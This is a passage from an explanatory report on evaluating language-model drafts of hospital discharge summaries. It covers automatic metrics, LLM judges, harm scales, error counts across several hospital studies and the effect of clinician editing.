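Human rating is slow, and many researchers have turned to automatic scores instead. In the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, 24 of the 30 studies used ROUGE scores, which measure shared wording, and ten relied on automatic scores alone.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between, and compares its length with the length of each text. Suppose the reference summary includes the instruction "please repeat the kidney blood test in one week" for Mrs Hale's GP.

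| Draft | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Clinically |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please repeat the kidney blood test in one month" | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | Wrong |
| "the GP should recheck renal function in seven days" | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | Right |

The dangerous sentence scores four times as high as the correct one. Newer metrics that compare meanings or medical terms reduce this problem, but Van Veen and colleagues found that all four automatic scores they tried correlated only weakly with physicians' judgements. The correlations were about 0.2, which means each score accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in those judgements.

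*Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* (2025) also found that ROUGE may be unreliable, though another automatic metric, UniEval, correlated well with human ratings. It studied conversations between doctors and patients, which are much shorter than a hospital record.

A better similarity metric would still not show whether a draft is as good as the clinician's summary. If the clinician's summary is the reference, it gets a perfect score by definition, and a draft can match that score only by resembling the summary. A draft that corrects the clinician's mistake loses marks. Overlap scores can still help developers notice that a new version of a tool writes very differently from the old one.

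### Models as judges

A more promising approach is to have an LLM read the patient's notes and the summary, then fill in the same questionnaire a clinician would. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested this with PDSQI-9 and measured agreement with physicians by intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries. Unlike AC2, this measure falls when nearly all the scores are alike, so raters who give almost every summary a high score cannot easily inflate it. The best judge, a reasoning model, agreed closely with the physicians and took under half a minute per summary, compared with about ten minutes for the physicians.

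A judge like this has one advantage over Groningen's raters, because it can read the whole record. But the summaries in the test came from models, and a comparison with clinicians also requires fair scores for clinicians' writing. Even people find clinicians' writing harder to score. The clinicians who checked statements for *VeriFact* agreed less often about human-written text than about LLM text. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *CareTransition-Audit*, the average completeness that different models reported for the same 50 summaries varied by 19 percentage points, more than the gap between drafts and clinicians in most studies.

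Automatic judges trained on clinicians' grades also learn the clinicians' grading habits. Hudson and colleagues found that their models matched reviewers' grades well for actions for the GP but less well for medication changes, where more than twenty reviewers may have applied different standards. They attribute the models' success to cues in language and structure, which can show that a section is vague but not that a drug is missing from it. Before a hospital relies on an automatic judge, it should test the judge with the full patient record and some summaries containing deliberate errors, including omissions, and count how many of the errors it catches.

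## Counting errors and rating their potential for harm

Some researchers have reviewers check each summary against the patient's notes, list every error and rate how much harm it could do. A hospital can then see what a summary left out and whether that could harm anyone, which it can't learn from a completeness score of 4 out of 5. This kind of review takes much longer than filling in a rating scale, so the studies tend to be small.

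### How reviewers count and score errors

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Two hospital physicians separately compared each summary with all the notes from the stay. They classed each problem as an omission, an inaccuracy or a hallucination, and scored its potential for harm. A third reviewer then merged their lists, counting an error once if both physicians had found it and averaging their two harm scores.

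The count depends on judgement at every step. A missing fact is an omission only if the reviewer thinks it mattered. The total also rises with the number of reviewers, because a second reviewer finds errors that the first one missed. A count that pools two reviewers therefore can't be compared with a count from one. The UCSF reviewers practised on two other hospital stays beforehand, and eight of them met the study's criteria for retraining.

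They scored harm from 0 to 7:

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience, such as mild and passing anxiety or pain |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm: an injury that is probably not permanent |
| 4 | Permanent harm: lifelong injury or greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
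| 7 | Death |

The UCSF team adapted this scale from one that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) designed for hospital incident reports. AHRQ (2012) has since simplified its own version, reducing the levels short of death to severe, moderate, mild and no harm. It also moved duration into a separate question, where "permanent" means a year or longer. The UCSF scale still combines severity with duration, and its levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, so the line between them is unclear.

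A bigger change is that AHRQ's scale describes harm that has already happened. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission, whose reporting form also uses severe, moderate and mild harm, asks how far the event will impair the patient's ability to function, allowing for treatment. A reviewer of a discharge summary has no injured patient to assess and has to imagine what the next doctor will do. One faulty summary for Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, omits that her doctors stopped ramipril. A reviewer who expects her GP to notice at the next blood test might score the omission 2, while one who pictures months of ramipril on damaged kidneys might score it 4. Reviewers can't settle this from the scale because it doesn't specify how likely a harm has to be before it counts.

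Raters disagree even about harm that has occurred. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports a survey that sent descriptions of incidents to thousands of hospital quality and safety managers. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 for the older version of the scale and 0.47 for the newer one. With the older version, managers had trouble telling "additional treatment" from "temporary harm", which are levels 2 and 3 on the UCSF scale. That confusion could change any result that depends on how many summaries score 3 or more.

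### An early count with no doctors to compare

The UCSF group had already counted errors in emergency-department summaries written by language models. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used 100 random visits by patients who went home the same day. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 each summarised the emergency doctor's note, which was typically about 800 words long. Two trainee emergency physicians checked each summary against that note.

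| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

The newer model made far fewer inaccurate statements but left things out almost as often. It also wrote less, 235 words against 370.

An emergency physician scored the potential harm of every GPT-4 error. The average was only 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more. Two of these were omissions: one summary didn't mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke response, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

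That hallucination was partly caused by the study's method. The software that removed identifying details from the notes had deleted the diagnosis too, and GPT-4 filled the gap with a guess. Williams and colleagues classified 15 of the 48 hallucinations as arising this way. A hospital's live system would have the missing words, so the 42% is probably too high for real use. The next largest group, 11 cases in which GPT-4 invented details of outpatient follow-up, is harder to excuse. A patient could wait a long time for an appointment that nobody had booked.

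The study found errors in 67% of GPT-4's summaries, but it included no doctors' summaries for comparison, so a reader can't tell whether that is a bad result. The group's study of inpatients measured how many errors doctors make.

### The UCSF inpatient study

The inpatient study covers 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days between 2019 and 2022, all on the hospital's general medical service. The researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties and stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. The token limit alone removed 4,831 stays and left 6,189 to sample from, so the study sampled only the shorter records from fairly short stays. The limit came from an early version of GPT-4, but by the time the researchers generated the summaries they had GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in four times as much text.

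GPT-4 Turbo received every note from the stay except those about the discharge and wrote the history of the illness and the hospital course, which form the narrative part of the summary. The study compared this text with the same part that a physician had written at the time.

Twenty-two senior physicians took part without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written each text. Fourteen were hospitalists, doctors who specialise in inpatient care, three worked in primary care, and five worked in skilled nursing facilities, which take many patients straight from hospital. For each stay, four of them read both narratives. Two were hospitalists, who also counted the errors, and two were from the other groups, who judged the writing without checking it against the notes.

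On overall quality the model averaged 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians 3.77 (p = 0.21). The model's narratives were more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and more coherent (4.16 against 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13). The error counts were further apart:

| Error type | Errors per narrative, physicians | Errors per narrative, model | Average harm per error, physicians | Average harm per error, model |
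|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.86 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Hallucination | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

The model made twice as many omissions as the physicians and about 40% more inaccuracies, both statistically significant differences. Hallucinations were about as common in the physicians' narratives as in the model's (p = 0.23). The researchers suggest that some of the physicians' "hallucinations" were facts they knew that weren't in the notes, but don't rule out ordinary mistakes.

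The average error was equally harmful whoever made it, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians. It would be easy to conclude from this that the two kinds of narrative are equally safe. But a patient is exposed to all the errors in a summary, and the model made more of them. Multiplying the number of errors by the average harm of each gives the expected harm per narrative:

| Error type | Physicians | Model | Difference |
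|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.86 × 1.74 = 1.50 | 1.75 × 1.65 = 2.89 | +1.39 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.63 | 0.93 × 0.88 = 0.82 | +0.19 |
| Hallucination | 0.31 × 1.00 = 0.31 | 0.23 × 1.00 = 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Total | 2.44 | 3.94 | +1.50 |

By this measure, the model's narratives carried about 60% more potential harm, and omissions account for more than 90% of the difference. The totals are only approximate, since adding up scores counts two errors at level 2 as equal to one at level 4. But the finding that the model's narratives carried more potential harm doesn't depend on that assumption. If two texts contain errors of similar severity, it is hard to see how the one with more errors could be safer.

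The hospitalists reached the same view when they scored each narrative as a whole. The model's narratives averaged 0.84 for potential harm and the physicians' averaged 0.36 (p < 0.001).

### Whether "comparable quality and safety" is a fair reading

In the study's 2024 preprint, the researchers concluded that LLMs could draft narratives "of comparable quality and safety" to physicians'. They had several reasons. Both overall harm scores fall below 1, the level for distress or inconvenience. Reviewers differ in how they understand the levels of a harm scale, so a gap of half a point may mean little clinically. The model's narratives contained six errors with the potential for permanent harm, and the physicians' contained five. The researchers also expected a physician to review and edit each draft before it was sent out.

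The claim about quality is fairly well supported. A rough 95% interval for the model's score minus the physicians', calculated from the p-value, is −0.26 to +0.06, well within a half-point margin. However, the study set no margin in advance, and the result differed between reviewer groups. The hospitalists, the only reviewers who had checked the notes, rated the physicians' narratives higher, at 4.04 against 3.76 (p = 0.007). The nursing-facility doctors tended to rate the model's higher, at 3.89 against 3.67 (p = 0.054). Their opinion matters because they receive these summaries, but they could not tell what was missing.

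The claim that reviewers preferred the two equally is weaker. Of 400 votes, 195 went to the physician's narrative, 143 to the model's and 62 to neither. The paper reports a p-value of 0.27, but recalculating it from the published counts shows that it tests whether hospitalists, primary care doctors and nursing-facility doctors differed in their preferences. A direct test of 195 against 143 gives a p-value of about 0.005 if every vote is independent. Four doctors voted on each stay, so the votes aren't independent, and the difference would stop being significant if votes on the same stay had a correlation of about 0.4 or more. Either way, the votes are poor evidence of equal preference.

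"Comparable safety" does not fairly describe these results. The same hospitalists scored both narratives from each stay without knowing which was which, so differences in how reviewers understood the scale don't explain a gap that consistently favours one kind of text.

The low average harm ratings are a better argument, since a typical narrative by a model or a clinician probably wouldn't hurt anyone. They support the claim that both kinds are fairly safe, but not that they are equally safe. The argument that drafts will be reviewed applies to edited drafts, which this study didn't test.

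The abstract of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* version still describes the quality as comparable, but it concludes more cautiously that using such narratives "after human review" may be a viable option for hospitalists.

### Newer models

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the closest thing to an updated count comes from a different kind of document. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, reviewers counted errors in records of the first senior ward round for patients with acute poisoning, written with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models have since overtaken both.

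| Errors per record | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| All | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |

The pattern closely resembles the one at UCSF. GPT-5.1 made about 1.7 times as many errors as the physicians, compared with 1.6 times for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the excess was again omissions, while fabrications were about equally common. The documents differ too much for the totals to show whether models have improved, but the excess of omissions isn't limited to one outdated model. If it comes from an instruction to be brief, a stronger model will leave things out too.

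### Why London found less harm in the drafts

The main London study found the opposite of the UCSF study on harm. Its doctors gave a harm score of 3 or more to 26.2% of the drafts' clinical summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. Other comparisons don't resolve the disagreement. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than a model's for patient safety, 4.50 against 4.06 out of 5. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with simulated cases, discharge summaries written by a model alone scored lowest on most qualities but about the same as clinicians' on possible harm.

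The UCSF and London studies differ in at least six ways that could matter:

| | UCSF | London |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' summaries | Routine, from one medical service | Routine, from a five-hospital group |
| Prompt | Developed on 100 other stays | Template designed with clinicians |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
| Harm scale | 0 to 7, after listing each error | A single score for each section |
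| How the result is expressed | Average score | Share scoring 3 or more |
| Sections rated | History and hospital course | Clinical summary; plan and requested actions |

The choice of sections to rate can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ. London's drafts scored 19 points higher than the clinicians' on the clinical summary, the nearest equivalent of the UCSF narrative. The plan may explain part of the difference, because London's clinicians did worst on it and the UCSF study didn't rate plans.

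The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-4o mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, so if the model were the cause, London's drafts should have been worse.

UCSF's use of an average and London's use of a cut-off of 3 could in principle reverse the order. Suppose every draft has one trivial fault and scores 1, while a fifth of clinicians' summaries score 3 and the rest score 0. The drafts then have the higher average, 1.0 against 0.6, but none of them reaches 3. At UCSF, physicians' narratives averaged 0.36, so at most 12% of their scores can have been 3 or higher, because 12% of 3 is 0.36. Even if no draft scored 3 or higher, the drafts could have led by at most 12 percentage points at London's cut-off. If the two scales are the same, the cut-off therefore can't account for the whole of London's lead.

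The studies may not have used the same scale. Yesil reports the London cut-off without specifying the scale, and a 3 would mean something quite different on a five-point scale. A different scale or stricter raters could explain why London's percentages are so high for both kinds of summary. But each study used one scale and one panel for both kinds, so neither possibility explains very well why their order changed between studies.

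The method of scoring may have contributed. UCSF's hospitalists had to list the errors in a narrative, including omissions, before they judged it as a whole. Doctors who give an overall score without first listing errors may be influenced by fluent writing. The split between hospitalists and nursing-facility doctors at UCSF shows that careful checking can accompany a less favourable view of the model. London's raters did have the record, though, and no published study has tested whether filling in a list of errors would have changed their scores.

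The remaining possible explanations are the prompt and the clinicians' summaries. The prompt probably explains part of the difference. Nearly all of the model's excess harm at UCSF came from omissions, and the researchers there think more explicit instructions could have reduced them. London's template required specific content in each section, and its drafts did better than the clinicians' summaries on completeness. But if a better prompt had cut the UCSF model's omissions to the physicians' rate of 0.86 per narrative, its expected harm would have fallen from 3.94 to about 2.47, which is level with the physicians' 2.44 but no better.

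A model probably also needs to be compared with weaker clinicians' summaries to come out well ahead, as it did in London. Raters there often refused to sign the clinicians' summaries, whereas raters in Groningen trusted nearly all of them, and the drafts did worse. UCSF's hospitalists gave the physicians' narratives a respectable 4.04 out of 5 and found the drafts more harmful. Three hospitals with different raters and different questions are limited evidence, but the weakness of the clinicians' summaries seems the most likely single reason for London's result.

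Existing data can't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the prompt, because each hospital had only one baseline and one prompt. A fairly simple experiment could separate them, with one panel scoring drafts from both prompts for the same stays alongside clinicians' summaries from both hospitals. Until then, a hospital should expect the answer to depend on how good its own summaries are.

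### Rare serious errors

A harm score averaged over 100 summaries can hide one that could lead to a patient losing their sight. In the study of emergency handoff notes, average completeness ratings were close, at 4.00 for the model and 4.16 for the physicians. But the model received a poor score of 2 in 12 of its 150 ratings, compared with three of 150 for the physicians.

Notes drafted by software from recorded consultations have a similar problem. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which reviewers examined 356 such notes. Clinicians typically changed only 9% of the text, yet 5.3% of the notes, or about 19, contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

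Overall scores can also hide serious errors. At UCSF, reviewers found six errors with a harm score of 4 or more in the model's narratives and five in the physicians'. Yet only one of the model's narratives, and none of the physicians', scored 4 or more overall. This may be because often only one of the two hospitalists spotted the serious error, and the other gave the narrative a low harm score. Ten of these 11 errors were omissions, which are easy to miss.

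Eleven errors are also too few to support a comparison. Six errors in 100 narratives are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 per 100, and five with about 2 to 12. The model could be making several times as many serious errors as the physicians, or a fraction as many, and this study would have had little chance of detecting the difference.

Finding no serious errors is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the chance that n summaries contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

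(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the "rule of three".

| Summaries checked, none with a serious error | Upper 95% limit on the true rate | Serious errors a year at that rate, for 20,000 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 645 | 0.47% | 93 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

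None of the 100 physician-written narratives at UCSF scored 4 or more overall, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. One of the model's 100 narratives did, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.7%. Even if raters in the London study had found no dangerous summaries among its 645 drafts, the study could not have ruled out 90 a year at a hospital of this size.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n, and finding none in 100 summaries would be consistent with a rate as high as 6%. The limit also applies only to patients like those in the sample.

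Few research teams could have doctors read 3,000 summaries against the full record. Reading each one once would take 500 hours at ten minutes per summary, the time London's doctors needed in the smaller study. Researchers could instead check summaries where serious errors are most likely, such as those for patients on blood thinners or with test results outstanding. This would find more serious errors in the same number of hours, but it couldn't give the rate for the whole hospital. Hospitals that already use a drafting tool could also log the serious errors that clinicians correct before sign-off. The log would cover far more summaries than any study so far, but it would miss every error that the clinicians overlooked.

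## What changes when a clinician edits the draft

The London, Groningen and San Francisco teams expect clinicians to check every draft before it leaves the hospital. The GP would then see only the edited version, so both its quality and its effect on the patient would depend on the editor as well as the model.

Editing can remove errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, while errors in a fluent draft can be harder for a hurried clinician to notice. In a paediatric emergency trial reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), doctors deleted 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

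### How many errors an editor has to catch

The UCSF error counts give a rough idea of how much an editor would have to fix. The model's narratives averaged 1.75 omissions and the physicians' averaged 0.86, so an editor would have to find and fix about 51% of the model's omissions to match the physicians (1 − 0.86 ÷ 1.75). The model's narratives averaged 0.93 inaccuracies and the physicians' 0.65, so fixing about 30% of the model's inaccuracies would be enough.

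Editing by clinicians may only just bring omissions down to the physicians' own rate. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which three clinicians from their own team checked model-written medical summaries. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. An editor with that catch rate would leave about 0.87 omissions (1.75 × 0.496) in each UCSF narrative, almost exactly the physicians' own rate. The match is partly luck, because the summaries and the reviewers were different. A doctor on a busy ward probably checks less carefully than a reviewer in a study, although one who treated the patient may notice gaps that an outsider can't.

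The CARE system helps clinicians edit the draft by using a model to score every sentence in the patient's notes for importance and for whether the summary covers it. It then highlights the important sentences that seem to be missing, and marks sentences in the summary that the notes don't support. With these flags, clinicians identified 60.3% of the omissions themselves, with no increase in review time. Together, the flags and clinicians covered 79.0%.

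The flags for omissions take a long time to check on long records, though. On a set of real discharge summaries, CARE highlighted an average of 236 sentences per stay, about two thirds of the notes. A doctor who reread them all would lose much of the time the draft had saved. Flags for unsupported statements take far less time to check, at about eight sentences per summary, and they caught 95% of the errors that a stronger model had labelled.

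### The 4Cs standard and the percentage edited

Small and colleagues at NYU ran the most detailed study of editing. They first needed to define a good hospital course, and a panel of eight physicians wrote the "4Cs" standard:

- **Complete:** it covers how the patient presented, the treatment in hospital, and how the problem had resolved by discharge.
- **Concise:** it includes only relevant information.
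- **Cohesive:** it tells an easy-to-follow story that makes the clinical reasoning clear.
- **Confabulation-free:** it is accurate, with no hallucinations or other erroneous entries.

Three senior physicians tried the standard on 24 hospital courses. They agreed well on the first three qualities, with intraclass correlations of 0.76 to 0.83. Small and colleagues did not check agreement on confabulation because they expected it to be rare.

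The researchers then took 100 general medical stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Ten residents read each patient's record for ten minutes, without the discharge narrative. They then had three minutes to edit each hospital course to meet the 4Cs standard, without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written it.

The main outcome was the percentage edited. Software counts the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original text into the edited one, a figure called the Levenshtein distance, and divides it by the length of the longer text:

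percentage edited = Levenshtein distance ÷ characters in the longer version

The faulty summaries for Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, show what this measures:

| What the editor does | Characters changed | Percentage edited |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects "one month" to "one week" | 5 of 170 | 3% |
| Deletes the CT scan that never took place | 39 of 208 | 19% |
| Restores the missing information about ramipril | 49 of 169 | 29% |
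| Misses the error | 0 | 0% |

The 3% edit in the table may be the most valuable, because a small change can correct a dangerous mistake. A low percentage can also mean that the draft was good or that the editor missed its errors, and a high one can mean that the editor dislikes the model's style.

Clinicians also differ widely in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot of software-drafted consultation notes, the typical change was 9%, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The quality of the drafts is very unlikely to have varied that much between physicians. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged, but they were not necessarily careless, since reviewers had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

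### What the NYU residents changed, and what they left in

| Average per hospital course | Model's | Clinicians' | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 | Below 0.001 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 | Below 0.001 |
| Percentage edited | 31.5% | 44.8% | Below 0.001 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 | Below 0.001 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 | 0.99 |
| Characters changed in total | 617 | 782 | 0.63 |

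The residents changed a smaller share of the model's text than of the clinicians', and Small and colleagues conclude that the model's text was closer to the standard. The difference is clearest in the number of characters added, which suggests that the residents were filling gaps in the clinicians' versions.

The model also had two advantages on this measure. Its texts were longer, so the same number of changes gives a lower percentage, and the total number of changes did not differ significantly. More importantly, the NYU team had spent six weeks developing a prompt to match the 4Cs, so the model's drafts would need fewer edits to meet that standard. The clinicians had written their hospital courses during ordinary work, without the standard in front of them.

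Eight hospitalists, who had not previously seen the standard, then compared the edited versions in pairs without knowing their origin. Two hospitalists judged each pair, giving 200 judgements. On each quality, a score of +5 means that the edited draft was slightly better and +10 that it was significantly better. Negative scores favour the clinicians' edited version.

| Quality | Average score | p-value |
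|---|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Concise | −1.02 | 0.20 |
| Cohesive | +0.70 | 0.60 |
| Confabulation-free | −0.98 | 0.002 |
| Composite (−40 to +40) | +1.70 | 0.46 |

The composite is the sum of the four scores, and it obscures the edited drafts' worse result on confabulation. Small and colleagues treat the 200 judgements as independent, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to +3.7 for the difference in composite score, so the edited drafts would have passed almost any non-inferiority margin. On confabulation the interval is −1.5 to −0.5, so they were significantly worse and would have failed a strict margin.

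The average of −0.98 comes from 200 judgements. The hospitalists saw no difference in 129, found the clinicians' version freer of confabulation in 52, and found the model's freer in 19. The difference was slight in 43 of those 52. Many of the problems were awkward phrases or events in the wrong order, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Nobody scored how much harm the remaining errors could do.

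Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors. William Small, the lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that clinicians are prone to "automation bias", a tendency to trust polished output and overlook its mistakes. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the hospitalists rated only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many errors the residents started with. The residents may have trusted the drafts too much, or the model's drafts may have contained more errors to begin with and the residents caught the same share in both kinds of text.

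In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) consider some time pressure essential to a realistic test, but they suspect that having only ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record made it harder for the residents to spot subtle errors.

NYU has since worked with Epic to link each fact in a draft to the note it came from. The links should make a wrong date or an invented scan quicker to check, but they help less with omissions.

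### Scoring the same drafts before and after editing

Two Asian studies scored clinicians' own texts, unedited drafts and edited drafts, so their results show the effect of editing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a large hospital in Seoul, the Korean study that JUCM summarised. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* is a randomised pilot from the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital.

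| Rating | Clinician-written | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul, conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, clinical utility (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Kyoto, discharge summary overall (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto, referral letter overall (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

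Edited drafts did better than the summaries clinicians wrote themselves in every row of the table. Unedited drafts did well in the Seoul study but came last in the Kyoto study.

#### Seoul

Six emergency physicians each wrote notes for the same 50 past cases in a simulated EHR. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for those cases in a different order. The drafts came from a small model that the researchers had trained further on the hospital's notes. This produced 300 manual notes and 300 edited ones. Three senior emergency physicians scored all the notes blind, seeing each of the 50 unedited drafts six times to make 300 for comparison.

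The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. The hospital's emergency department sees about 60,000 patients a year, and its physicians discharge roughly 70% of them. At the median saving of 35 seconds per note, the tool would save doctors about 400 hours a year. But every physician wrote the manual notes first, so they already knew each patient's case when they saw the draft. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the editing faster and the errors easier to spot.

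To rule out raters recognising drafts they had already seen, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the first 50 cases that each rater scored. The edited drafts were significantly better than the manual notes on clinical utility. Song and colleagues also report "noninferiority" on completeness (p = 0.06), correctness (p = 0.96) and conciseness (p above 0.99). However, they set no non-inferiority margin and the p-values come from tests for a difference, so these results don't show non-inferiority.

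Rough intervals calculated from the published figures suggest that the edited drafts were at worst about 0.13 points lower on any of the three ratings. The researchers could therefore have claimed non-inferiority within a margin of 0.25 points if they had chosen that margin before seeing the data.

Surprisingly, editing lowered the scores for completeness and correctness. Conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23, so the physicians probably trimmed the drafts and may have cut some useful content. The fall in correctness is harder to explain and may not be real. The raters agreed least on correctness (an intraclass correlation of 0.39), and neither fall remained statistically significant when the analysis covered only the first 50 cases.

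An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one hallucination, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the hallucination, but the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often doctors catch hallucinations, since five out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. Of the 36 manual notes corresponding to the drafts with omissions, 21 lacked the same item. Song and colleagues infer that these items were unimportant, but doctors in a hurry also forget important things.

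The edited notes kept much of the draft's wording. Their average ROUGE-L score was 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the note the same physician had written an hour earlier. Only one of the six physicians produced edited notes that were at least as close to their own earlier notes as to the draft. Doctors save time by accepting the draft's choice of what to include, so they will often leave out what the draft omits, even when they would have included it if writing without a draft.

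#### Kyoto

The Kyoto trial randomised 21 doctors, and 17 finished. The four who dropped out did so before learning their group. Eight doctors edited the model's drafts and nine wrote from scratch, using the same templates without the model's instructions. Each doctor produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented eye patients.

Edited drafts scored higher than the doctors' own texts on a ten-point scale, but the difference was significant only for referral letters (1.17 points, p = 0.004) and not for discharge summaries (0.84 points, p = 0.12). According to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *llm assisted vs manual writing for clinical documentation*, the trial was meant to test whether editing a draft would "improve (or at least maintain)" quality. Whether quality is at least maintained is a non-inferiority question, but the researchers did not test it against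 a margin. The 95% interval for discharge summaries runs from −0.24 to +1.91, so a half-point margin would have been enough to show non-inferiority.

That is encouraging for such a small trial, but there are reasons to doubt the ratings. Only one specialist scored each case, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed. Two of the five raters had also written the invented records, and the department had developed the tool with the company that sells it. The 48 unedited drafts of each document came from only six records, with the model's temperature set to 0. Many were probably near-copies, so their low scores may reflect only about six distinct drafts of each.

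Editing and writing times did not differ significantly. Editing a discharge summary took 59 seconds less than writing one, with an interval from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Editing a referral letter took 53 seconds longer than writing one, with an interval from 7 seconds less to 113 seconds more. The researchers suspect that doctors spent longer reshaping a fixed template for letters because letters vary more in style.

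The two studies may differ on the value of editing because the editors worked differently. The Kyoto doctors spent about six and a half minutes on each discharge summary, including reading an unfamiliar record. The Seoul doctors spent half a minute on a much shorter note that they had already written once. The Kyoto drafts also left more to improve, because a small general-purpose model had filled in a template, whereas the Seoul model was trained on the hospital's own notes.

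### The Stanford ward pilot

Stanford tested drafts in live care, whereas the studies in New York, Seoul and Kyoto took place away from patients. The test ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed ward with 11 hospitalists. MedAgentBrief, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 1,274 drafts, and Grolleau and colleagues published the results in 2026.

The hospitalists used content from the drafts in 219 of 384 discharge summaries, or 57%. They also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts:

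| Feedback on 100 unedited drafts | Number |
|---|---|
| With an omission | 25 |
| With an inaccuracy | 20 |
| With a hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |
| Potential for severe harm | 0 |

Stanford's own news article gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to 110.

In the moderate case, the draft recorded that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators judged that the summary posed no risk.

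The treating doctors rated the drafts, which is a strength because they could notice gaps in the notes themselves. But they chose which drafts to comment on, giving feedback on 40% of those they used and only 7% of those they didn't. If doctors ignored drafts because they were poor, the worst ones are mostly missing from the table. A hospitalist filling in a form between patients will also find fewer errors than two trained reviewers with the full record, so 25 drafts with an omission is probably an undercount. Drafts written the night before discharge could not include anything that happened on the final day.

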